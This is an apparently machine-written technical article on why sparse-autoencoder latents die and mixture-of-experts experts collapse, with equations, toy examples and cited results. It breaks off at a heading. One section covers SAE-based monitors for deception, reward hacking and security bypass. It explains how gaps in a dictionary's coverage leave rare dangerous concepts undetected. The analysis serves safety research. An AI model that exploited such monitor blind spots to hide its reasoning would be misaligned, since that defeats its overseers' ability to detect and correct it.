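# Dead Latents in Sparse Autoencoders and Collapsed Experts in Mixtures of Experts: Causes, Remedies and the Coverage of Rare Concepts

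## Sparse autoencoders, mixtures of experts and their unused units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers train SAEs to find out what a model represents. A mixture of experts (MoE) is a model layer made up of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. Developers use MoE layers to give a model more parameters without a matching rise in computation.

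Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and mixtures of experts serve different purposes, but both select a few units from many for each input. Both can also finish training with a large share of units that are never selected, or that are selected but have no effect. It is unclear whether this is one failure or several. The answer affects whether a remedy from one field can work in the other, and how far anyone can rely on an SAE to monitor a model for rare and dangerous behaviour.

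### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model represents each meaningful concept as a direction in this space. Here, a concept is something the model represents and a person could name, even if no one has found it yet.

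A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but models seem to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do so by using directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Place three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let one concept be present with strength *t*. Reading the activation along that concept's direction gives *t*, and reading it along either of the others gives −*t*/2. Replacing negative readings with zero then recovers all three values exactly, although the plane has only two dimensions. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one in which no concept is present. Superposition therefore works well only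 when concepts are sparse, so that few of them occur together.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE is meant to undo superposition. It has many more units, called latents, than the activation has dimensions. The largest SAE trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) had 16 million latents. Each latent *i* has an encoder row $\mathbf{u}_i$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, which it adds to the output. The set of all decoder directions is called the dictionary.

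The encoder subtracts a learned offset $\mathbf{b}$ from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and gives each latent a score. In the older design the score includes a learned constant $c_i$, and a function known as ReLU sets negative scores to zero:

$$z_i = \max\big(0,\ \mathbf{u}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + c_i\big)$$

Gao and colleagues replaced this with top-k selection, which drops the constant, keeps the *k* highest scores as the values $z_i$ and sets all the others to zero. In both designs the decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

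$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Training adjusts all these vectors to make the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$. The ReLU design needs a second term, with weight $\lambda$, to keep the number of active latents low:

$$L = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The top-k design fixes that number directly, so its main loss is the squared error alone.

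In this example, the dictionary consists of the three directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) in the plane. The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the offset and constants are zero, and *k* is 1. For the activation (2, 0.3), the scores are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. Only the first latent fires, so the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. The ReLU design would choose the same latent, but its penalty would shrink the output. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the latent outputs 1.9 rather than 2. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer top-k selection.

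### The mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every token passes through the same feed-forward network at a given layer. An MoE layer puts *N* experts in its place, each a feed-forward network of its own, together with a small router. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, describe the standard form. The router holds one vector $\mathbf{r}_i$ for each expert and computes the score $s_i = \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$. The layer runs the *k* experts with the highest scores, a set written $T$, and adds up their outputs with weights $p_i$:

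$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i\in T} p_i\,E_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Designs differ in how they turn scores into weights. A common choice, which Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, uses as the general formula, makes the weights of the selected experts sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, normalized over those two experts. Other designs normalize over all four, which would give 0.64 and 0.24. Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* explains that the first method is preferred because, with many experts, the weights of the chosen few could otherwise sum to well below one.

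The router's choice of experts matters much more than the exact weights it gives them. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a test on a model that runs eight experts per token. Discarding the router's weights but keeping its choices raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 50 per cent, while choosing eight experts at random raised it by 1,667 per cent.

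Set side by side, the two constructions look like this:

| | Sparse autoencoder (top-k) | Mixture-of-experts layer |
|---|---|---|
| Score of unit *i* | $\mathbf{u}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})$ | $\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ |
| Selection | *k* highest scores | *k* highest scores |
| Output | $\mathbf{b} + \sum_{i\in T} z_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$ | $\sum_{i\in T} p_i\,E_i(\mathbf{x})$ |
| Main training goal | reproduce $\mathbf{x}$ | predict the next token |

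SAEs and MoE layers score and select their units in nearly the same way, but the selected units do different things. A latent always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, while an expert computes a new output for each input. A large MoE layer has hundreds of experts, whereas an SAE dictionary has thousands or millions of latents. An SAE is also separate from the model it describes, whose weights stay fixed during SAE training. A wasted latent therefore makes the SAE less useful for studying the model, while a wasted expert makes the model itself less capable.

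### Dead latents and collapsed experts

A dead latent is one that has not fired over a set number of tokens. Templeton and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues followed them. This definition can misclassify latents for very rare concepts. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37 per cent chance of not firing in that window, even if it works perfectly.

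Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures up to 90 per cent of latents died, which made reconstruction substantially worse and wasted much of the computation. They cut the share to 7 per cent in their 16-million-latent dictionary, partly with AuxK, an extra training term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, note that if 70 per cent of a dictionary of 32,000 latents are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts with a latent each. The live latents may then each have to represent several concepts, which is the overlap that the SAE was supposed to remove.

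Expert collapse means that some experts receive almost no tokens, or receive tokens but contribute almost nothing. The survey *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026) warns that usage of the term varies, and thresholds vary too. The survey flags any expert whose load, or share of tokens, is below the even share *k*/*N*, where *k* of the *N* experts are selected for each token. With two of 64 experts selected, the even share is 3.125 per cent. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on MoE diffusion models, counts an expert as dead only when its load in a batch is below a tenth of the even share.

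Even the more lenient of these tests is far stricter than the test for latents. If 128 latents in a dictionary of 131,072 fire on each token, a latent with an even share would fire on one token in 1,024, or nearly 10,000 times in the 10-million-token window. Yet a single firing is enough for it to count as alive. Having 5 per cent dead experts is therefore very different from having 5 per cent dead latents.

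Collapse wastes the main advantage of an MoE, the extra parameters in its experts. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 2,000 training runs and found that performance kept improving as they added expert parameters, even when the layer held 128 times as many as it used on any one token. An expert that gets no tokens takes up memory without improving performance. The most heavily used experts become overloaded, and some systems drop the tokens that exceed an expert's capacity. Most developers therefore steer the router to use experts evenly, often with a load-balancing loss, an extra training term that penalises uneven load.

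### What a monitor needs from a dictionary

Safety researchers are interested in dictionaries mainly because they hope to use them to monitor a model's internal activity. An operator chooses latents that represent worrying concepts and raises an alarm when one of them fires strongly enough. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to backdoors in code, to deception and power-seeking, and to dangerous content such as the making of bioweapons. They caution against reading too much into these findings, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

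Companies have since used this idea. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that used latents for deception, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and similar concepts to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, lists "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" among the learned latents. Outside the AI laboratories, Rakuten has used classifiers built on SAE latents to flag personal data token by token, according to *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026).

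Someone who knows the target concept and has labelled examples may do better with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, than with a dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison across 500 named concepts in which five such supervised methods outperformed SAE latents. Mallagundla and Patel consider the wider question contested and cite results on both sides. The stronger argument for a dictionary is that it can propose concepts nobody thought to list, but its gaps are also hardest to see when it is used this way. An operator who has not trained a probe for a concept knows that the concept is unmonitored, whereas a dictionary comes with no list of the concepts it lacks.

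Reconstruction error will not reveal such a gap. In the earlier example, the 0.3 in the activation (2, 0.3) could have come from a fourth concept, with direction (0, 1), for which the dictionary has no latent. The reconstruction (2, 0) would still capture 98 per cent of the activation's squared length. A dictionary that had the missing latent, and let two latents fire per token, would reconstruct the activation exactly. But if the concept appears once in a million tokens, this would lower the average squared error by only 0.00000009. Without that latent, though, the monitor would miss the concept every time. Real dictionaries leave much more room for omissions than this toy one. Those of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

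What a monitor needs is coverage, the degree to which the concepts that matter are detected by some latent or known set of latents. A low count of dead latents is weak evidence of coverage, because it is easy to run together three separate claims:

- **The unit is used.** A latent fires, or an expert receives tokens. Counting is enough to establish this.
- **The unit does something useful.** Its contribution improves the reconstruction or the model's predictions. To find out, researchers remove the unit and measure what changes.
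- **The concept is detected.** A known latent, or set of latents, fires when the concept is present. Testing this takes examples of the concept, including unusual ones, and a count of how many the latents miss. It also takes examples without the concept, to count false alarms.

A unit can be active but contribute little to the model, and a useful unit can still miss cases of the concept it represents. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MoE models in which whole layers of experts received well-balanced loads, yet switching those experts off barely changed the models' quality. In SAEs, Shi and colleagues discuss a latent that fires fairly reliably on words beginning with S but stays silent on "short", where a more specific latent takes over. A monitor that relied on the first latent alone would miss that word, even though the latent is alive and useful. An SAE with many dead latents can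 still detect specific concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and images, in a dictionary where only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

Researchers have offered three explanations for why units go unused or concepts go missing. The first is that a unit the layer does not select for an input gets no learning signal from that input, so it cannot improve on it. Simon and colleagues argue instead that latents can be dead from the start, because a large constant offset in the activations determines, before training begins, which latents can fire. The third explanation is that a rare concept adds so little to the training loss that an SAE may never learn a latent for it, even if every latent in the dictionary is alive.

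## The view that unselected units stop learning

Gradient descent, which trains both SAEs and MoE layers, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, a measure of how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. If a weight has no influence on the output for a given input, its gradient for that input is zero, so training on that input does not change the weight. Top-*k* selection removes the influence of every unit outside the top *k*. On this view, dead latents and collapsed experts are the same failure, in which a unit that never reaches the top *k* is never trained and so does not improve enough to be selected.

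### Why an unselected unit has no gradient

Take the top-k SAE first, and write $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the reconstruction error. For a latent in the selected set $T$, differentiating the squared error gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i} = -2\,z_i\,\mathbf{e},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{u}_i} = -2\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{e})\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})$$

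Training moves weights against the gradient, so the decoder direction of a latent in $T$ moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed. Its encoder row moves towards the input if firing more strongly would have reduced the error, and away from it otherwise. A latent outside $T$ has $z_i = 0$, so its decoder gradient is zero. Its encoder gradient is also zero, because a slight change to the encoder row leaves $z_i$ at zero. The same holds in the ReLU design for any latent with a negative score. The sparsity penalty does not change this, because a latent that outputs zero incurs no penalty.

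In an MoE layer, an expert outside $T$ adds nothing to the output $\mathbf{y}$, so none of its weights has a gradient. The router is slightly more complicated. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{y}$, and let the router normalize its weights over the selected experts only. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i} = p_i\,\big(\mathbf{g}\cdot E_i(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{y}\big)\,\mathbf{x}\quad\text{for } i\in T$$

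and zero for every other expert. The bracket compares one expert's output with the weighted mix of all the selected ones. Training raises the expert's score if its output would lower the loss more than the mix does. With *k* = 1 the expert is the whole mix, the bracket is zero and the router learns nothing. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, whose layer most later MoE designs follow, accordingly rely on *k* being greater than 1 to train the router.

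Some routers are an exception because they normalize over all the experts before selecting, as in the top-1 layers that *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2022) analyses. Every score then appears in the denominator of the selected expert's routing weight, so the unselected router rows do get a gradient. But that gradient depends only on how the selected expert's output affects the loss. With three scores of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.48, the routing weights are 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. If the selected expert's output lowers the loss, training raises its score and lowers each of the other two by about half as much. The unselected scores rise only when that output increases the loss, and the unselected experts' own weights still get no gradient.

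### How early winners keep winning

A small SAE shows the feedback loop. It has three latents in the plane, *k* = 1 and an offset fixed at zero. The inputs alternate between A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and point in similar directions. Each latent starts with an encoder row equal to its decoder direction: (0.5, 0.5) for latent 1, (0.4, 0.3) for latent 2 and (0.3, 0.4) for latent 3. Latent 2 points in the same direction as A, and latent 3 in the same direction as B, but both are shorter than latent 1. The learning rate, which scales each correction, is 0.25.

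| Step | Input | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | Score of latent 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.265 |
| 2 | B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.085 |
| 3 | A | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.031 |

At step 1, latent 1 wins and outputs 0.7 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.35, 0.35), which leaves an error of (0.45, 0.25). The correction changes latent 1's encoder row to (0.64, 0.605) and its decoder direction to about (0.66, 0.59). Its score on B rises from 0.70 to 0.87. Latents 2 and 3 keep their starting values throughout.

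Latent 1 can never reconstruct both inputs exactly. At best, it points midway between them, which leaves a squared error of 0.02 on each. Latents 2 and 3 would reconstruct both inputs exactly if they were twice as long. Latent 1's updates also raise its score on inputs it was not trained on. On the new input (0.8, −0.6), latent 2 would have won at the start, by 0.14 to 0.10, but after step 3 latent 1 wins with a score of 0.15.

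Shazeer and colleagues saw the same pattern in real MoE layers, where the router tended to settle on the same few experts for every input. They called the imbalance self-reinforcing, because favoured experts train faster and the router then selects them still more, and they credit Eigen and colleagues with describing it in 2013. The initial advantage can be pure chance. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a study of image classifiers, points out that random starting weights and random batches give experts unequal weights before the first update, and that some experts may then never get a gradient. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) notes that if only one expert is left in use, the model is no more powerful than an ordinary one without experts.

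Latents come to represent different things because each learns from only a small share of the tokens and has a zero gradient on the rest. A zero gradient is a problem only when a unit has it on every input.

### Routers and experts learn from the same tokens

In 2026, Ahrac and colleagues showed that the loop is stronger for experts than it first appears. They compared the gradient of a router row with the gradients inside the expert that the row selects. Each neuron on the input side of an expert holds a vector $\mathbf{w}$ and computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\mathbf{w}$ is a multiple of $\mathbf{x}$, as is the router row's gradient, shown above. Under plain gradient descent, the router row and the expert's input weights therefore both accumulate weighted sums of the tokens that the router has sent to that expert. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric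 coupling. If an expert is neglected, neither its router row nor its own neurons come to match any group of tokens.

Most developers train with AdamW, which rescales each coordinate separately and keeps some momentum from earlier updates. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge that under AdamW the shared history makes alignment likely but does not guarantee it. Momentum and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) can also move a weight whose current gradient is zero. An idle unit may therefore drift or shrink, but neither effect carries information about the tokens it is missing.

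They looked for coupling in the open models OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles, they found that the higher the router scored a selected expert, the more strongly that expert's input neurons tended to respond. Differences between selected and unselected experts were less consistent across models. In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly through both input-side matrices, called gate and up, in all 16 layers. In Qwen3 the difference appeared only in the gate matrix, and in DeepSeek-V4-Flash it appeared mainly in the up matrix. In OLMoE the correlation between score and response was already present after 5,000 training steps but weakened after 20,000, so coupling does not simply keep increasing throughout training.

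Two interventions give stronger evidence. In the first, Ahrac and colleagues kept OLMoE's choice of experts fixed and removed the component along the router's direction from the experts' input. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for 32 comparison directions taken from the same experts' weights; in the remaining layer, it slightly lowered the loss. The experts thus use the information that the router selects on. In the second, they trained a one-billion-parameter model in which each router row was not learned but set to a running average of the tokens its expert had received. Training perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40, which suggests that much of what a router learns is a summary of past assignments. Predictions were clearly worse for the rarest tenth of target tokens and no worse for the most frequent.

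The coupling is even closer in a latent. Its encoder row also accumulates the inputs on which it fired, each multiplied by a number, while its decoder direction accumulates the errors that remained when it fired. An expert's output matrix learns in a similar way, from the error signal that reaches the layer's output. A latent can therefore be regarded as an expert with a single neuron, whose router row doubles as its input weights. The match between router and expert that Ahrac and colleagues had to look for in MoE models holds in a latent by construction. When a latent drops out of the top *k*, the vector that determines whether it fires and the vector it adds to the output both stop learning.

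### A fixed budget of matches

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) puts sparse autoencoders and mixtures of experts into one framework. The units' scores for the tokens in a batch form a table, with a row for each token and a column for each unit. The layer may activate only a fixed number of cells, which Ayonrinde calls token–feature matches, and the aim is to choose the cells that minimize the error.

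TopK SAEs match each token with *k* latents. MoE researchers call the same rule token choice: each token goes to its *k* highest-scoring experts. Under the alternative, expert choice, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens. Ayonrinde applies expert choice to dictionaries as the Feature Choice SAE. Token choice does not guarantee that every unit receives a token. In Ayonrinde's experiments, a batch held 1,536 tokens and 0.8 per cent of latents were active on each, an average of about 12 matches per latent per batch. Under token choice, some latents can get hundreds of matches and others none.

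All these rules rest on the assumption, which Ayonrinde states explicitly, that the highest-scoring matches matter most for reconstruction. This is reasonable for trained units, but an untrained unit's score is a poor guide to what it could contribute after training, as latents 2 and 3 in the example above illustrate.

The framework also suggests that latents can decline gradually. Ayonrinde ranked the latents of the dictionaries released by Gao and colleagues by how often they fired. The frequencies roughly followed a Zipf curve, on which frequency falls in inverse proportion to rank, with a small adjustment at the top. Beyond about rank 20,000, however, latents fired less often than the curve predicted. Ayonrinde attributes this shortfall to a gradual feedback loop in which latents that fire less get fewer updates, become less useful, fire even less and eventually die. The shortfall is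 consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because the lowest-ranked latents may represent concepts that are rarer than a Zipf curve predicts. Distinguishing the two explanations would require tracking individual latents through training to see whether they start firing less before they become less useful.

### Units that never won in the 1980s

The problem predates both literatures and appeared in competitive learning, a family of methods from the 1970s and 1980s. Each unit holds a vector, and for each input, only the unit with the nearest vector wins and learns. In the common version named after Teuvo Kohonen, the winner's vector moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the input. A unit whose vector starts far from all the data may never win and so never move. Wang (2000), in *Balancing the competition*, calls such units "dead nodes". Wang adds that the outcome is least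 predictable when the inputs form a continuum rather than separate clusters. The units may then divide the inputs fairly evenly, or one unit may win them all.

DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), credits Rumelhart and Zipser with noticing the problem in 1985 and proposing two remedies. One was to let the losers move towards the input as well, but much more slowly. The other was to give each unit a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. DeSieno objected that the first remedy distorts the result by pulling the units towards the average of all the inputs, and developed the second into what he called a conscience. Let $f_j$ be the fraction of recent competitions that unit *j* has won, out of *n* units. The unit receives a bonus of

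$$b_j = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{n} - f_j\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The method subtracts this bonus from the squared distance between the unit's vector and the input, and the unit with the lowest result learns. With 15 units and $\gamma$ = 10, a unit that has never won gets a bonus of 0.67, while one that wins a fifth of the time has a handicap of 1.33. When all the data lie between 0 and 1, as in DeSieno's tests, no squared distance within that range exceeds 1, so these amounts are large enough to override distance altogether.

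DeSieno trained 15 units on random numbers that clustered near zero, with every unit starting at 0.5. Under ordinary Kohonen learning, the units had not spread out properly after 32,000 inputs, and in runs with other learning rates several had never won. With the conscience, all 15 were winning about equally often after 3,200 inputs. In another test, DeSieno removed all the data between 0.2 and 0.4. Without the conscience, a single unit crossed the gap, and from then on only that unit could win the inputs on the far side, even though the data were densest there. Latent 1 has the same kind of monopoly in the example above.

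This history is good evidence that the feedback loop is general to winner-take-all learning, since some units in DeSieno's networks never won even though the networks had no language model, router or decoder. The remedies recur too. One of the balancing rules that Ahrac and colleagues tested on MoE models is nearly the same as DeSieno's "conscience" mechanism. It adds a bias to each expert's score, raising the bias when the expert's load is too low and lowering it when the load is too high.

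### Where experts and latents differ

Even if the mechanism is the same, its consequences differ, first because experts train together with the rest of the model. Chi and colleagues showed that the gradient reaching a token's activation contains a combination of the router's rows, which tends to pull the activation towards the row of the expert that processed it. Tokens sent to the same expert therefore grow more alike, and the router becomes more likely to send them to that expert again. Chi and colleagues argue that this pull squeezes activations towards a space with no more dimensions than there are experts. Their experiments used 32 experts in a model with 768 dimensions. The selected latents in an SAE cannot change their inputs in this way, because the SAE reads a model whose weights are fixed.

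Joint training also makes it easier for a model to compensate for a lost expert. An expert is a whole network that can learn to handle many kinds of input, and the layers around it can adapt to whichever experts remain in use. Pavlitska and colleagues found an extreme case in image classifiers trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause errors. Routing had collapsed onto a few experts, and when every image was sent through one fixed expert, some of these experts withstood attacks better than the full model with its router. This shows that one expert can do a whole layer's work, but it does not show that collapse is harmless, because each layer had only a handful of experts and the result concerns resistance to attack rather than general ability. Idle experts may also be selected again later in training, because the layers below keep changing the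 tokens that reach the router, whereas for an idle latent only the offset and the rival latents change.

A latent adds only one direction. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, another latent can represent it only by pointing somewhere between that concept and another, as latent 1 did, and then its firing no longer distinguishes the two. The model doesn't adapt to the missing latent either. The concept stays in the model's activations, and the model can still use it. A missing latent is therefore a worse failure than a lost expert for someone monitoring a model for a dangerous concept.

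The two systems also differ in how much use is healthy, so low use is a fairly reliable sign of trouble in an expert but an ambiguous one in a latent. Experts benefit from an even load because, as Shazeer and colleagues note, uneven loads can cause memory and performance problems when the experts run on separate machines. DeSieno also aimed for equal use, because a code that divides its inputs into equally likely regions carries the most information per symbol. Concepts in text, however, are far from equally common. On the curve that Ayonrinde fitted for GPT-2, the most active latent fires about 2,600 times as often as the one ranked 20,000th. An expert used that much less than the busiest one would count as collapsed by any of the usual thresholds, but a latent may be working perfectly if its concept is that rare.

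Finally, the argument explains why a dead unit stays dead better than it explains why the unit died. A chance advantage at the start may be enough for experts, because there are few of them and a small lead affects a large share of tokens. Latents need a stronger cause. In the earlier example of a dictionary with 131,072 latents, even a latent with a thousandth of the average share would fire about ten times on average in the 10-million-token window. If the firings were independent, its chance of having none, and so of counting as dead, would be below one in 10,000. A small random disadvantage therefore cannot leave most latents dead unless the loop first magnifies it enormously. A cause that suppresses the same latents on nearly every token, such as the constant offset that Simon and colleagues describe, would produce that result directly.

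## The view that latents die because of how activations are distributed

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings and auxiliary losses on the activations of different models. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72 per cent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from over 80 per cent in early layers to under 20 per cent in later ones. The SAEs all used the same top-*k* selection, so the feedback loop alone cannot explain these differences. Simon and colleagues attribute them to the activations and argue that, in the worst cases, most latents are dead before training starts.

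### A constant part and a varying part

Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the mean activation over all tokens. The score that latent *i* gives to an activation, often called its pre-activation, then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{u}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{u}_i\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{u}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Only the second part depends on the token. The SAE's offset $\mathbf{b}$ is often zero at the start of training, in which case the constant first part is $\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}$, which depends on how closely the latent's encoder row aligns with the mean.

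Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's encoder row has length 1 and a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate, the coordinate adds 10 to the latent's score. The rest of the score has a standard deviation of about 1, so the latent fires on every token. With a weight of −0.01, the coordinate subtracts 10 and the latent never fires. Whether a latent fires depends on the text only if its weight on that coordinate is very close to zero.

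Simon and colleagues measure the problem with a single ratio, the size of the mean over the size of the per-token variation:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. If the activations in the example have 768 coordinates, $\gamma$ is about 36.

### Two ways to be dead at the start

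The top-k SAEs in this study set negative scores to zero before selecting the *k* highest. A latent can therefore be dead by ReLU, meaning its score is below zero on every token, or dead by top-k, meaning it sometimes scores above zero but never ranks among the *k* highest.

Both rates follow from the geometry of random directions. Encoder rows start as random vectors of length 1 in a space of *d* dimensions. The constant part then varies from latent to latent with a standard deviation of $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and the varying part changes from token to token with a typical standard deviation of $\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over *N* tokens, the varying part peaks at roughly *C* standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *N* = 100,000, *C* is 4.26. A latent never fires if its constant part is further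 below zero than this peak can lift it. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, which leaves

$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Entering the top *k* is harder. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts largely determine the ranking, so nearly the same *k* latents win on every token. Among *n* latents, the bar then lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations up the distribution of constant parts, and

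$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With *k* = 64 and *n* = 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give:

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $\Phi(-0.85)$ = 20% | $\Phi(1.57)$ = 94% |
| 20 | $\Phi(-0.21)$ = 42% | $\Phi(2.21)$ = 99% |

The last column also counts the latents in the middle column, because a latent that never scores above zero never enters the top *k*. At $\gamma$ = 5, about 20 per cent of latents are dead by ReLU, and another 74 per cent sometimes score above zero but never enter the top *k*. As $\gamma$ grows, the middle column approaches 50 per cent, since half of all random directions point away from the mean. The last column approaches 99.2 per cent, which is every latent except the 64 best aligned with the mean.

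Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead after 100,000 tokens without firing, while the usual window is 10 million. Using the longer window would hardly change the prediction. It would raise *C* to 5.20 and lower the top-k figure at $\gamma$ = 5 from 94 to 92 per cent.

### How well the formulas fit

In synthetic data, where the researchers could set $\gamma$ directly, a higher $\gamma$ always produced more dead latents, and the ReLU formula closely matched the observed rates. They then measured 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for ReLU death and 0.89 for top-k death. A correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the cases by $\gamma$ also ordered them by death rate.

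These correlations depend on Simon and colleagues' choice to first rescale every token's activation to the same length. Without this step, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, is −0.61. The choice is reasonable because multiplying an activation by a positive number does not change which latents rank highest on it. The ReLU formula also predicts too many deaths in some protein-model layers, because real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one ESM3 layer, the varying part typically peaked at 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, which is enough to activate many latents that the formula counts as dead.

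### How dead latents recover

Training can repair the damage if the offset $\mathbf{b}$ learns the mean, because the constant part of every score then disappears. To see how this happens, the researchers trained synthetic SAEs with $\gamma$ = 20 for 2 million steps, once normally, once with AuxK and once with $\mathbf{b}$ frozen.

Latents that were dead by top-k recovered within about 200,000 steps in all three conditions. They recovered without a gradient of their own because the live latents first learned to reconstruct the mean and then reduced their outputs, which lowered the score needed to enter the top *k*. Latents that were dead by ReLU recovered much more slowly, and with $\mathbf{b}$ frozen they never recovered. Only a change in $\mathbf{b}$ can raise such a latent's score above zero, because its encoder row has no gradient.

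The offset $\mathbf{b}$ approaches the mean slowly for two reasons. The gradient of an encoder weight scales with the input, so a large mean produces large updates to the weights but not to $\mathbf{b}$. And once the live latents reconstruct the mean, little error remains to push $\mathbf{b}$ towards it. When the researchers froze everything except $\mathbf{b}$, it reached 99 per cent of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in ordinary training it had reached only 87 per cent after a million steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

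The absolute size of the mean, as well as $\gamma$, affects how many latents stay dead. AlphaFold3 and the ninth layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and in both about 98 per cent of latents started dead. But AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as long as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3's share of dead latents was still 98 per cent, while ESM3's had fallen to 83 per cent.

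AuxK trains dead latents on the error that the live ones leave, but it cannot revive a latent whose scores start below zero. It sets negative scores to zero before computing the latent's contribution, so the gradient is also zero. AuxK helps instead by preventing new deaths, which occur when live latents reduce their outputs and some fall below zero and die by ReLU. At $\gamma$ = 20, these deaths cancel about half of the top-k recoveries. AuxK prevents most of them by giving latents outside the top *k* a gradient while their scores are still positive, but at $\gamma$ = 30 it no longer prevents most of them.

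### Subtracting the mean

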